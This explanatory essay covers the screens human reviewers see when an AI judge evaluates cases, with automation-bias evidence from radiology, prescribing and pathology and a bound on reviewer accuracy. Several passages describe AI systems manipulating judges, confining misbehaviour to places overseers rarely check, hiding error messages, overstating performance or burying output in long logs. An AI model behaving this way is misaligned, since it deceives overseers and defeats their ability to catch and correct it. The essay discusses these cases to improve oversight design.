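# What human reviewers see when AI does the evaluating

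## The reviewer's place in the pipeline

In human review of AI evaluation, an AI system assesses every case in a large set and a person checks some or all of its assessments. The cases may be chatbot answers, social media posts, medical scans, company accounts or the logs of software agents. Organisations work this way because they have more material than people can read and do not trust the AI system to decide alone. Some also have a legal reason, since the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act's requirements include that overseers can interpret an output, override it and stay alert to their own tendency to defer to it.

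The AI judge is the AI system that scores, labels or ranks the cases, and the verdict is its output on a case. The reviewer is the person who can accept or overturn that verdict. The review screen is everything the pipeline shows the reviewer about one case. It can show as little as a score, or it can include the raw input, which is the original material the AI judge had to assess, complete and unsummarised.

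### One case, from input to consequence

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. One passage gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot, so human annotators marked the answer as contradicting its source. Kumar and colleagues then gave the answer alone to an AI judge three times, and each time the judge found nothing wrong. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer and cited the range.

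Their experiment stopped at the verdict, but in a working pipeline a person then reviews it. Suppose her screen shows only "no error found" and the answer, a fluent, modest reply that declines to guess. She accepts the verdict because nothing in front of her is wrong. If the screen also shows the three passages, she can find the range in a minute and overturn the verdict.

Developers collect ratings like hers and train a model towards outputs that people rate highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Her acceptance becomes a small reward for answers that wrongly cite a lack of information. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a pipeline that used both an AI judge and human raters to check the facts in sentences from the company's Gemini models. The AI judge settled the cases on which it was confident,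 and people rated the remaining 280 of 1,918. Dividing cases between people and the AI by a rule like this is called routing.

Elsewhere the decision bears on whether a company releases a model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes an agent that probes a model for unwanted behaviour. The agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts (full records of an AI agent's messages, actions and tool results) "which a human must review". *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, reports 2,300 sessions for each model, with a separate judge model scoring behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic uses such scores in its public case for a release. In July 2026 it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit.

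In content moderation, when a reviewer accepts a verdict, somebody's post comes down. In June, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said AI does half of its content review. In November, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relayed complaints from Meta staff that the systems remove posts they should leave up and that users find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people in its latest tests, and that users can appeal. An appeal gives Meta a chance to correct a wrong removal, but there is no such process for a rating that has gone into a training run.

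### Three causes of a wrong verdict

The judge in the second-floor case went wrong because it lacked an input. A judge can also make a mistake despite having everything it needs, or reach a wrong verdict because someone deliberately influenced it. A designer has to distinguish these causes because a screen that exposes one may not expose another.

Honest error is the most familiar. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three language models for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a body that settles disputes over public procurement. None passed the written part, and the grades that AI judges gave often diverged from those of the official examining committee. Those models are old now. But honest error persists in the October 2026 experiments of Kumar and colleagues, who tested three AI judges on a public benchmark of claims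 to check against a source. With the source in view, the judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.775 to 0.795. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance.)

Without the source, the same judges scored 0.565 to 0.587. The weakest judge with the source beat the strongest without it, although their prices differed at least tenfold. Buying a better judge is therefore a poor way to make up for a missing input, and so is hiring a better reviewer who can't see that input either.

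Information can also be lost after the judge finishes its evaluation. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that monitored a commercial transaction agent and scored it on three axes. Of 30 confirmed defect patterns, 15 fell in areas that none of the axes covered, including safety and recovery from mistakes. The judge could mention a suspected bug in its free-text notes, but the check that decided on release never read them. A reviewer who sees only the three scores misses the same information.

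A manipulated judgment is a wrong verdict that someone, or the system under evaluation, caused on purpose. Both people and AI systems can write the material under assessment to sway an AI judge. Honest errors occur wherever the judge is weak. The important difference for reviewers is that a manipulator can choose which cases the judge gets wrong and make those errors look plausible to them. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could predict where its overseer is unlikely to look and confine its problem behaviour to those places.

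Training can produce much the same result without anyone intending it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF on the assumption that human raters see only part of what happened. In the simplest example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. A rater who sees no error message does not know whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failure. If raters assume that nothing went wrong, they reward hiding failures, and the assistant learns to do it. More generally, training may make a system optimal for how things look to the rater but not optimal in fact. If each situation always produces the same view for the rater, such a system must overstate its performance, give up some real performance to make a good impression, or do both. The theorem assumes idealised raters, and Lang, Foote and colleagues argue that this idealisation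 is generous.

### How a verdict changes the person who reads it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both from aviation and monitoring tasks with older automated systems. It also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

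*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured how often people missed a dangerous drug (omission errors) or withheld a safe one (commission errors) when alerts were wrong. In the experiment, 120 senior medical students worked through nine scenarios in a simulated prescribing system. Every scenario contained one drug that the patient must not have. Students missed it in 49.1% of scenarios with no alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. In the remaining scenarios, the system failed to flag the dangerous drug and falsely flagged a safe one. Students then missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of scenarios. They withheld the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% when they had no alerts.

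The students could open a standard drug reference with one click at any time and had been instructed to double-check against it, but they relied on the alerts, or the absence of alerts, instead of checking. Even checking may not be enough. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people examined all the information that would have exposed a wrong recommendation and followed it anyway, an effect called "looking but not seeing".

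A reviewer makes an error of omission by approving a bad answer that the AI judge passed, and an error of commission by confirming the removal of a harmless post that the judge flagged.

Jain and colleagues count over-reliance only where people do worse with the AI's help than without it on cases the AI gets wrong. A reviewer who misses 70% of wrong verdicts may be deferring to the AI or may have hard cases, and telling which requires comparison with a group working unaided on the same cases. The opposite failing, under-reliance, is to remain wrong when the AI is right. Human factors researchers speak of misuse and disuse of automation; *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on automation bias among pathologists, describes a stricter measure from an earlier review, which counts the cases in which a person first judged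 correctly and then switched to match a wrong output. This separates deference from difficulty, but it works only if the pipeline records the reviewer's opinion before it shows the verdict.

Anchoring means being pulled towards a value or opinion one has already seen, and it can affect even a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. If an AI judge gives an essay 9 out of 10, a reviewer might think this too generous and enter 7, when she would have given 4 working alone. In a log of accepted and overturned verdicts, she would appear independent because she changed the score.

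Scalable oversight is the family of methods that use AI to help people supervise AI on work they could not check unaided. Some researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" may also refer to getting through a large number of cases. A review screen with an AI verdict on it is a modest example of scalable oversight, though awkwardly, the help comes from the same system the reviewer is there to check.

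### Catch rate and false overturn rate

A reviewer's performance can be measured with two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI verdicts that the reviewer correctly overturns. The false overturn rate is the share of correct AI verdicts that the reviewer overturns. An invented example shows why a designer needs both. An AI judge decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers then review them all, using either Screen A or Screen B.

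| | No reviewer | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts overturned (of 100) | 0 | 37 | 21 |
| Correct verdicts overturned (of 900) | 0 | 90 | 18 |
| Errors left at the end | 100 | 153 | 97 |
| Final accuracy | 90.0% | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 37% | 21% |
| False overturn rate | 0% | 10% | 2% |

Screen B gives higher final accuracy than Screen A but catches fewer errors. On accuracy alone, Screen A is worse than having no reviewer. This is because the pile has nine correct verdicts for every wrong one, so raising the false overturn rate by one percentage point spoils nine cases, while raising the catch rate by one point saves one. When wrong verdicts are rarer, as we hope manipulated ones are, leaving every verdict alone has an even greater advantage in accuracy.

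The choice of screen depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With screen A, reviewers catch 16 more errors than with screen B but also make 72 more false overturns, so A is better if a missed error does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a false overturn. The harm from a missed error seems to exceed that ratio easily in an audit for sabotage by an AI agent, but it may not in routine moderation with a working appeals process.

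In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) make the same separation, reporting people's accuracy on items the AI gets wrong separately from their accuracy on items it gets right. They warn that assistance can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong, which is the figure that matters for oversight. One of the two kinds of AI help they tested had this effect. The two rates alone don't show whether a reviewer has become better at telling good verdicts from bad, because she could move from the figures in one column towards those in the other just by becoming more willing to overturn verdicts.

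### The limit that any screen imposes

What the screen shows limits how well the reviewer can tell good answers from bad ones. In the example of the house with the second floor, if the screen shows only the answer and "no error found", an assistant that truthfully reports a gap in its passages and one that falsely reports a gap produce identical screens, so the reviewer will treat them the same way. If she overturns a fifth of such answers, she catches a fifth of the bad ones and wrongly overturns a fifth of the good ones. However experienced she is, her catch rate minus her false overturn rate will be zero.

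Most screens are less hopeless, because sound and manipulated cases look somewhat different on average. Total variation distance measures how different. Take any collection of possible screens, and compare the probability that a wrongly judged case produces a screen in that collection with the probability that a correctly judged case does. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any collection can give. It is 0 when the two kinds of case produce the same screens equally often and 1 when they never produce the same screen. For every reviewer,

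catch rate − false overturn rate ≤ total variation distance.

The screens on which a reviewer overturns the verdict form one such collection. Her catch rate is the probability that a wrongly judged case produces a screen in that collection, and her false overturn rate is the same probability for a correctly judged case. The difference between the two rates is therefore one of the gaps, so it cannot exceed the largest. If she decides differently on different days, the difference is an average of the gaps for several collections, which cannot exceed the largest gap either. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same inequality to limit how well any attacker can tell two sources of data apart.

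Suppose, as a toy example, that a screen shows how many unexplained gaps there are in an AI agent's log, and that the two kinds of case divide up like this:

| | No gap | One gap | Several gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cases | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Manipulated cases | 40% | 30% | 30% |

A reviewer who overturns whenever there is any gap catches 60% of the manipulated cases and wrongly overturns 30% of the sound ones, a difference of 30 points. A reviewer who requires several gaps catches 30% and wrongly overturns 10%, a difference of 20 points. No rule achieves a difference above 30 points, so the distance is 0.3. Equivalently, as *The matrix-vector complexity of $Ax=b$* (2026) reviews, if both kinds of case are equally common, the best possible guesser correctly identifies which kind a case is with probability ½(1 + 0.3), or 65% of the time.

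If an AI system summarises the log for the reviewer as either "serious gaps" or "no serious gaps", and treats a single gap as not serious, sound cases come out as "no serious gaps" 90% of the time and manipulated cases 70% of the time. The distance has fallen to 0.2, and training reviewers will not recover the missing ten points. Summarising can leave the distance unchanged if it discards only what the two kinds of case have in common, but it can never increase the distance. Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) states it for randomised procedures too, so it covers a language model that words its summary differently on every run.

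The inequality applies only to summaries of the material already in hand. A system that runs a new search or repeats a test adds evidence, which can make the two kinds of case easier to tell apart. A reviewer can do the same by calling someone for more information. Her prior knowledge helps her notice differences that are on the screen, which brings her closer to the limit on how well the displayed material can separate the cases but doesn't raise that limit.

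Manipulation makes the ceiling unstable. If the AI judge's errors are honest, the bottom row of the toy table describes the judge, and one could measure it and rely on the result for a while. But a manipulator can influence that row and benefits from making it resemble the row above. An estimate of the distance between the two rows based on honest errors, or on errors that experimenters planted, may therefore be far too large for cases of deliberate manipulation.

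### Why more information can still hurt

By itself, the inequality favors showing the reviewer everything, since adding material never lowers the ceiling. But reviewers with limited time may work far below it. Suppose only one line in a 400-line transcript reveals that a case was manipulated. The reviewer has time to read 40 lines and doesn't know which to choose, so she finds that line 10% of the time. If she is instead given a 40-line extract that includes the line in 60% of cases, her catch rate rises to 60%, even though the ceiling drops from 100 points to 60.

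Transcripts of AI agents put reviewers in this position. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents producing reasoning, plans, tool calls and messages faster than people can meaningfully review them. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which reviewers stop paying attention to what they approve. Lang and colleagues include a case in which the AI system buries its output in overly verbose logs, so training can also reward length.

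Kumar and colleagues found that AI judges kept 98% of their ability to find errors when they saw only the most relevant 11% of a source document. Placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered their performance by two to five percentage points. These results suggest that a screen could show a well-chosen extract and still include nearly all of what the reviewer needs. AI judges don't get tired, however, so the figures are weak evidence of how badly clutter affects a person.

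Some additions to what reviewers see do harm even when they are short. An AI's verdict takes a second to read, but it can draw attention away from the evidence. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts alongside the evidence it had gathered, the raters did worse than unaided raters on the cases the AI had got wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence did no worse than unaided raters on those cases.

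In most pipelines, an AI system picks the extract, often the AI judge itself. If manipulation has swayed that system, it may leave out the line the reviewer needs to see. The reviewer with the 40-line extract then catches nothing, while her colleague skimming the full 400 lines still has a one-in-ten chance of finding that line.

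## Showing scores, labels and marks: evidence from radiology

Radiology has some of the best-controlled experiments on the simplest thing a review screen can show, a bare verdict. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually establishes the correct answer, and the reader can nearly always see the raw input. The experiments change only what the AI contributes, which may be a category, a percentage, the word "abnormal", a box around a suspicious spot, or nothing. They therefore measure how a verdict affects someone who can see the evidence against it.

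Most of these studies use mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Readers grade them on a standard scale called BI-RADS, where 1 and 2 mean harmless, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader finds, and specificity is the share of healthy patients she correctly clears. A reader catches the AI's error when she finds a cancer it missed or clears a healthy patient it flagged, so her catch rate is her sensitivity on the AI's missed cancers and her specificity on its false alarms.

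The AI's errors in these experiments were either ordinary mistakes or ones the experimenters planted, and nobody was trying to make the reader miss a cancer.

### Wrong categories and wrong percentages

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

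| Readers' experience | Graded correctly, suggestion right | Graded correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the comparison is between different mammograms, not between aided and unaided readings of the same 12. If those 12 were harder to grade, part of the gap would have appeared without any AI. The figures show that readers tended to be wrong when the AI was wrong, but not that they over-relied on it in the strict sense of doing worse with the AI than without it.

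In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists graded each breast in 15 mammograms, with the AI's suggestion hidden behind a button. The suggestions were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. Radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right, 28% when it was wrong, and 61% when they left it unopened. The 61% is only a rough baseline because the radiologists chose when to look, but harder cases probably don't explain the whole drop from 61% to 28%.

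In the same experiment, some of the radiologists first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, some watched one about its promise, and others watched both or neither. Their errors did not differ significantly between groups, but with 92 people spread over seven groups, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, dealt with the problem of harder cases by holding the cases constant. Twenty radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented cases, without images. Each report included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, with a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it, and the version a resident saw was chosen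 at random.

Residents early in their training recommended the right next step for the patient in 77.3% of cases when given an accurate estimate and 45.3% when given a wrong one. In the malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

This experiment is the one here that most resembles reviewing a chatbot's answer or an agent's log, because the residents judged a text with the AI's numerical estimate attached. They often sensed when the estimate was wrong, and their median confidence in it was 2 out of 5 in those cases, compared with 4 when it was sound. Yet in 19.4% of the misleading cases where they graded the findings correctly, they still chose the next step that fitted the AI's estimate.

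Each group had only ten residents, and the right answers were those two radiologists had agreed on. The residents saw an estimate with every case, so the experiment compares good advice with bad advice but doesn't show how they would have done alone.

Hiring senior reviewers may not protect against errors. Training protected the advanced residents almost completely, but it gave much less protection to the most experienced readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in error between more and less experienced readers.

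### A one-word label, and whether it stays on file

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) adds the missing comparison with unaided reading. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image and the experimenter read the result aloud. The experimenters, not a real AI, chose these labels, and they labeled four cancers as normal and eight healthy chests as abnormal.

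In one session, the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file. In another, the experimenter said the results would not be saved. In the last, the results stayed on file and a box outlined the suspicious region whenever the label was "Abnormal".

| | No AI | Label, kept on file | Label, deleted | Label and box, kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, among 4 that the AI called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
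| Needless scans, among 8 healthy chests that the AI called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

This is over-reliance in the strict sense. The same people looked at the same images, and a one-word label raised the share of the four cancers they missed from almost none to a third. The experimenters had picked cases that radiologists would probably get right alone, so a competent reader could have caught most of these errors.

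The comparisons between displays are much less reliable than the comparison with no AI. Bernstein and colleagues dropped one reader who suspected what they were testing, which left five. With five readers and four cancers, each session had 20 cancer readings, so one decision changes the result by about five percentage points. The gap between 33.0% and 20.7% is two or three decisions.

Keeping the AI's result on file made readers follow it slightly more often. Needless scans were more common when the result was kept than when it was deleted (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). Missed cancers were also more common, but not significantly (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that readers see agreeing with a recorded AI opinion as safer, because a later investigation would reveal any disagreement. Their readers faced no real investigation, so the effect could well be larger in a hospital.

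That complicates the common remedy of making reviewers accountable. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch thinks automation bias weakens when people feel accountable for their own decisions. The effect may depend on what they have to answer for. A reviewer who must answer for wrong outcomes has a reason to check the AI's verdict, but one who only has to explain her disagreements with the AI has a reason to agree with it. Designers of an evaluation pipeline can rarely delete the verdicts, since people need them for audits, but they can avoid requiring reviewers to justify a decision only when it overturns the AI's.

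### When the screen shows no mark

Many radiology systems mark the regions that look suspicious and leave the rest blank, without giving a verdict on the whole image. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how the absence of a mark affects readers. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial system that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The AI's errors were real, but the experimenters deliberately included many of them, choosing 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases in which it raised a false alarm.

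On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On its false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

The fall fits a result that Bernstein and colleagues report from a 2004 mammography experiment with an older kind of detection software. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used it said that cancer was present, compared with 46% of a separate group who read without it. The screen showed nothing false at the site of the cancer in either experiment. But a reader who knows that the software has examined the whole image can take an unmarked area to mean that nothing is there, which gives her a reason to dismiss a faint density she has noticed.

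Specificity rose even though the AI had wrongly marked the images of healthy women. Without AI, readers had recalled most of these women, so they were already finding plenty to worry about. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one such case, in which six of ten readers flagged the woman without AI. When the AI placed three marks on her images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, only two readers flagged her. For a reader who is already suspicious, a mark with a score of 10 is close to reassuring, and the unmarked areas around it are even more so.

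If readers were generally more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, that would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and the two medians alone cannot rule this out. Because the AI round always came second, other changes between the rounds could also have affected the results.

The experimenters also tracked the readers' eyes, but accounts of the results conflict. AuntMinnie reports shorter fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) on the cancers that the AI missed. The abstract by Taib and colleagues reports them on the false alarms, where the average fixation fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a passage from the full paper that agrees with the abstract, describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks. On the missed cancers, the rate of fixations fell instead, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second.

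In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, treats these data as the explanation for the missed cancers, writing that "the visual search itself contracted". It did contract, but over a 25-second reading, the median for images without marks, the difference is less than one pause. That seems too little to explain a 32-point loss in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, as the prescribing students who looked without seeing had done.

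A similar pattern appears when the AI replaces the first of two readers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the AI alone found 83.6% of cancers, nearly the same as the 84.3% found by radiologists working as first readers. After a second radiologist had made the final decision, sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. Second readers may recheck a colleague's reading more thoroughly than a machine's. The AI may also miss cancers that are hard for the second reader to find, in which case she would add less however carefully she checked.

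### Boxes and heatmaps

If a bare verdict misleads people, the obvious fix is to show which part of the image led to it. Boxes outline a region, and heatmaps colour the image by how much each part contributed to the AI's output.

The boxes in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues seemed to help, as readers missed 20.7% of the cancers instead of 33.0% (p = 0.04). But a box appeared only when the AI labelled an image "Abnormal", and it had labelled all four of these cancers normal, so the improvement came on images without a box. Bernstein and colleagues propose that boxes saved effort on the flagged images and left readers with more attention for the others. That is possible, but the box session always came last, when readers were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time, and no session combined boxes with deleted results. The difference amounted to two or three decisions, which practice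 alone could have produced.

The strongest result in favour of heatmaps comes from an experiment led by Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with an AI's grades, then with the grades and heatmaps. The experimenters had shifted 30% of the grades by one category without telling the readers. In half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's grade before deciding, and in the other half they saw it after a first reading.

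| | AI grade only | AI grade and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong grade, AI shown first | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Changed a correct first reading to match the wrong grade, AI shown second | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Heatmaps appear to halve the rate at which readers follow wrong AI grades, but the order of the phases is again a reason for doubt. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the phases ran in sequence, with the heatmaps third. By then the readers had spent a whole phase with an AI that was wrong in three cases out of ten, and they may have learned to distrust it. The gap of at least a month between phases makes particular images harder to remember, but readers would still have their opinion of the system. The effect is also smaller in the adjusted analysis, where the odds of following a wrong grade fell to 0.56 times their former level, compared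 with about 0.38 from the raw counts. The adjusted figure would mean a fall from the starting rate of 36.1% to roughly 24%.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues avoided the problem of order by randomising radiologists into groups. Some saw only the AI's suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open both a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. Errors did not differ significantly between the groups. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases that offered one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

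The small groups weaken this null result, and so do the heatmaps, which did not show a real model's mistakes. A senior radiologist had drawn them by hand around the area most likely to look diseased. A map from a model that relied on a shadow or a clip might have given the readers more reason to object, or it might have drawn their attention to the wrong place.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans unaided, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. The heatmap was again added last, so practice should have worked in its favour. These figures combine all cases, so a heatmap could still help on the few that the AI got wrong.

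There is therefore little evidence that showing locations protects readers from wrong AI verdicts. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows which areas influenced the model's assessment but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. When the AI misses a cancer, the heatmap may highlight only areas where there is no cancer.

The bottom row of the table above shows that some radiologists who made a first reading before seeing the AI's grade still followed it when it was wrong. The two rows are not directly comparable, because the top row includes readers who would have made the same mistake alone, while the bottom row counts only those who were right and then changed their minds. Counted the same way, the AI-first rate would probably be lower than 36.1%, so the experiment gives no sign that seeing the AI second is safer. In contrast, *The optimal use of computer aided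 detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports fewer misses when detection marks appeared only after a first search.

### How an AI can improve results and still mislead

However, radiologists did better with AI than without it in the largest trial, Sweden's MASAI, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, that specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and that AI support cut the reading workload by 44%.

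This trial is much better evidence than any of the reader experiments because it took place in real screening, where decisions affected patients. But it measured all cancers together, and the AI was right about most of them, so the result doesn't show how radiologists did on the cancers the AI got wrong. An invented example with 200 cancers shows how a benefit of that size can hide a large loss on those cases.

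| | AI marks the cancer (180) | AI misses the cancer (20) | All cancers (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found without AI | 135 (75%) | 14 (70%) | 149 (74.5%) |
| Found with AI | 153 (85%) | 8 (40%) | 161 (80.5%) |

With AI, readers find 18 more of the cancers it marks and 6 fewer of those it misses. Patients as a group benefit, even though readers find only 40% of the cancers the AI misses, down from 70% without it. At these rates, the AI would have to miss more than a quarter of all cancers for its support to do more harm than good. The findings of Taib and colleagues and of the Swedish trial could therefore both be correct.

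Pathologists showed both effects in a single experiment. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists diagnose 115 slides of throat tissue with and without AI, randomising which came first. AI raised their sensitivity for invasive cancer from 82.7% to 88.8%, but they still missed cancer in 35 readings when using it. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those readings, which all involved the same six slides. Pathologists working without AI recognised the cancer on four of those six slides.

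On all six slides, the screen showed a low confidence score for the AI's diagnosis, with a heatmap available beside it, but the less experienced pathologists accepted the diagnosis anyway. The pathologists also missed another 15 cancers that the AI had identified correctly, mostly with high confidence, and downgraded them to a precancerous condition. Showing a confidence score therefore did not reliably make people check doubtful diagnoses or accept sound ones.

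Gaze data suggest why AI marks can both help and harm readers. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with AI support looked longer at the cancers, looked at less of the breast, and became more accurate. Hall (2025) reports that the experiment included 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and that an overall measure of accuracy improved by 4%. Concentrating on the marked regions helps when the marks are right but does harm when the cancer is elsewhere, and an average over mostly correct marks will not show that harm.

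The middle column of the invented table matters most for a pipeline that faces deliberate manipulation, because a manipulator can choose which cases fall into it. A trial of overall benefit, however large, gives no estimate of the catch rate on those cases. The reader experiments come closer because they isolate wrong verdicts, but they probably overstate the catch rate, since some of the experimenters deliberately chose errors that a good reader could spot.

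How often the AI errs also matters. It was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases in the study by Dratsch and colleagues and in 28 of 60 in the one by Taib and colleagues, far more often than in a working clinic. Readers who see that many errors may grow wary, while a long run of good verdicts in daily use may make them less so. An editorial that Hall quotes warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

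### Choosing what to display

These radiology experiments show that an AI verdict can sway readers even when the raw input is on the screen. They don't show how a score-only screen would perform, because almost every reader had the full image. A reviewer who sees only a score is in a worse position to judge than any of these radiologists. She can notice a score that looks out of line with similar cases, but otherwise her approval adds almost no information.

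The reviewer's confidence adds little evidence either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), residents graded mammograms alone and then reconsidered with the AI's output. According to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the AI changed the grade in 9.7% of readings and changed the resident's confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2%. When only their confidence changed, residents attributed this to trust in the AI 83.4% of the time, and seldom to a second look at the image. A pipeline that treats a reviewer's certainty as support for the verdict may therefore be counting the AI's opinion twice.

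If the screen shows a score, it should also explain the scale. Pesapane points out that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes. RSNA relays a proposal to reduce automation bias by showing the probability of each output. That may help, but the low confidence scores in the pathology experiment and the wrong percentages in the residents' experiment are reasons not to depend on it.

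A graded mark may be better than a one-word label. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the label "Abnormal" raised needless scans from 51.4% to above 80%, while in the one by Taib and colleagues, marks with visible scores were associated with fewer needless recalls. The experiments differ too much for a firm conclusion, since the first used chest X-rays and invented verdicts and the second used mammograms and a real system. But a score of 10 out of 100 shows a reader that the level of suspicion is low, which the label "Abnormal" leaves out.

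Location marks help a reviewer check what the AI flagged, because she can look at the marked spot and judge whether the AI was right. They don't help her find what the AI missed, and they may make her less likely to find it. In a review of agent transcripts, highlighting the suspicious lines would let reviewers dismiss false alarms quickly, but it would also make the other lines look free of problems. The designer would need another way to get reviewers to read those lines.

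Marks also need a threshold, and raising it reduces false positives but increases misses. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies with 447,676 screening examinations, reports this effect for one commercial system. When its threshold rose from 3 to 9, the proportion of false positives fell from 71.8% to 10.8%, while the proportion of false negatives rose from 0.02% to 0.12%. The false-negative proportions are small because few women who are screened have cancer, but the increase means six times as many misses.

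According to AuntMinnie, the Nottingham team behind the eye-tracking experiment advises vendors to keep missed cancers to a minimum, because readers can dismiss false alarms. The team also wants no increase in the number of marks, since images with four or more took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for images with none. These goals conflict for a given model, because the only way to make it miss fewer cancers is to lower its threshold, which adds marks. A better model could meet both goals, but a designer using the present one must decide how much extra reading time to accept to avoid a missed cancer.

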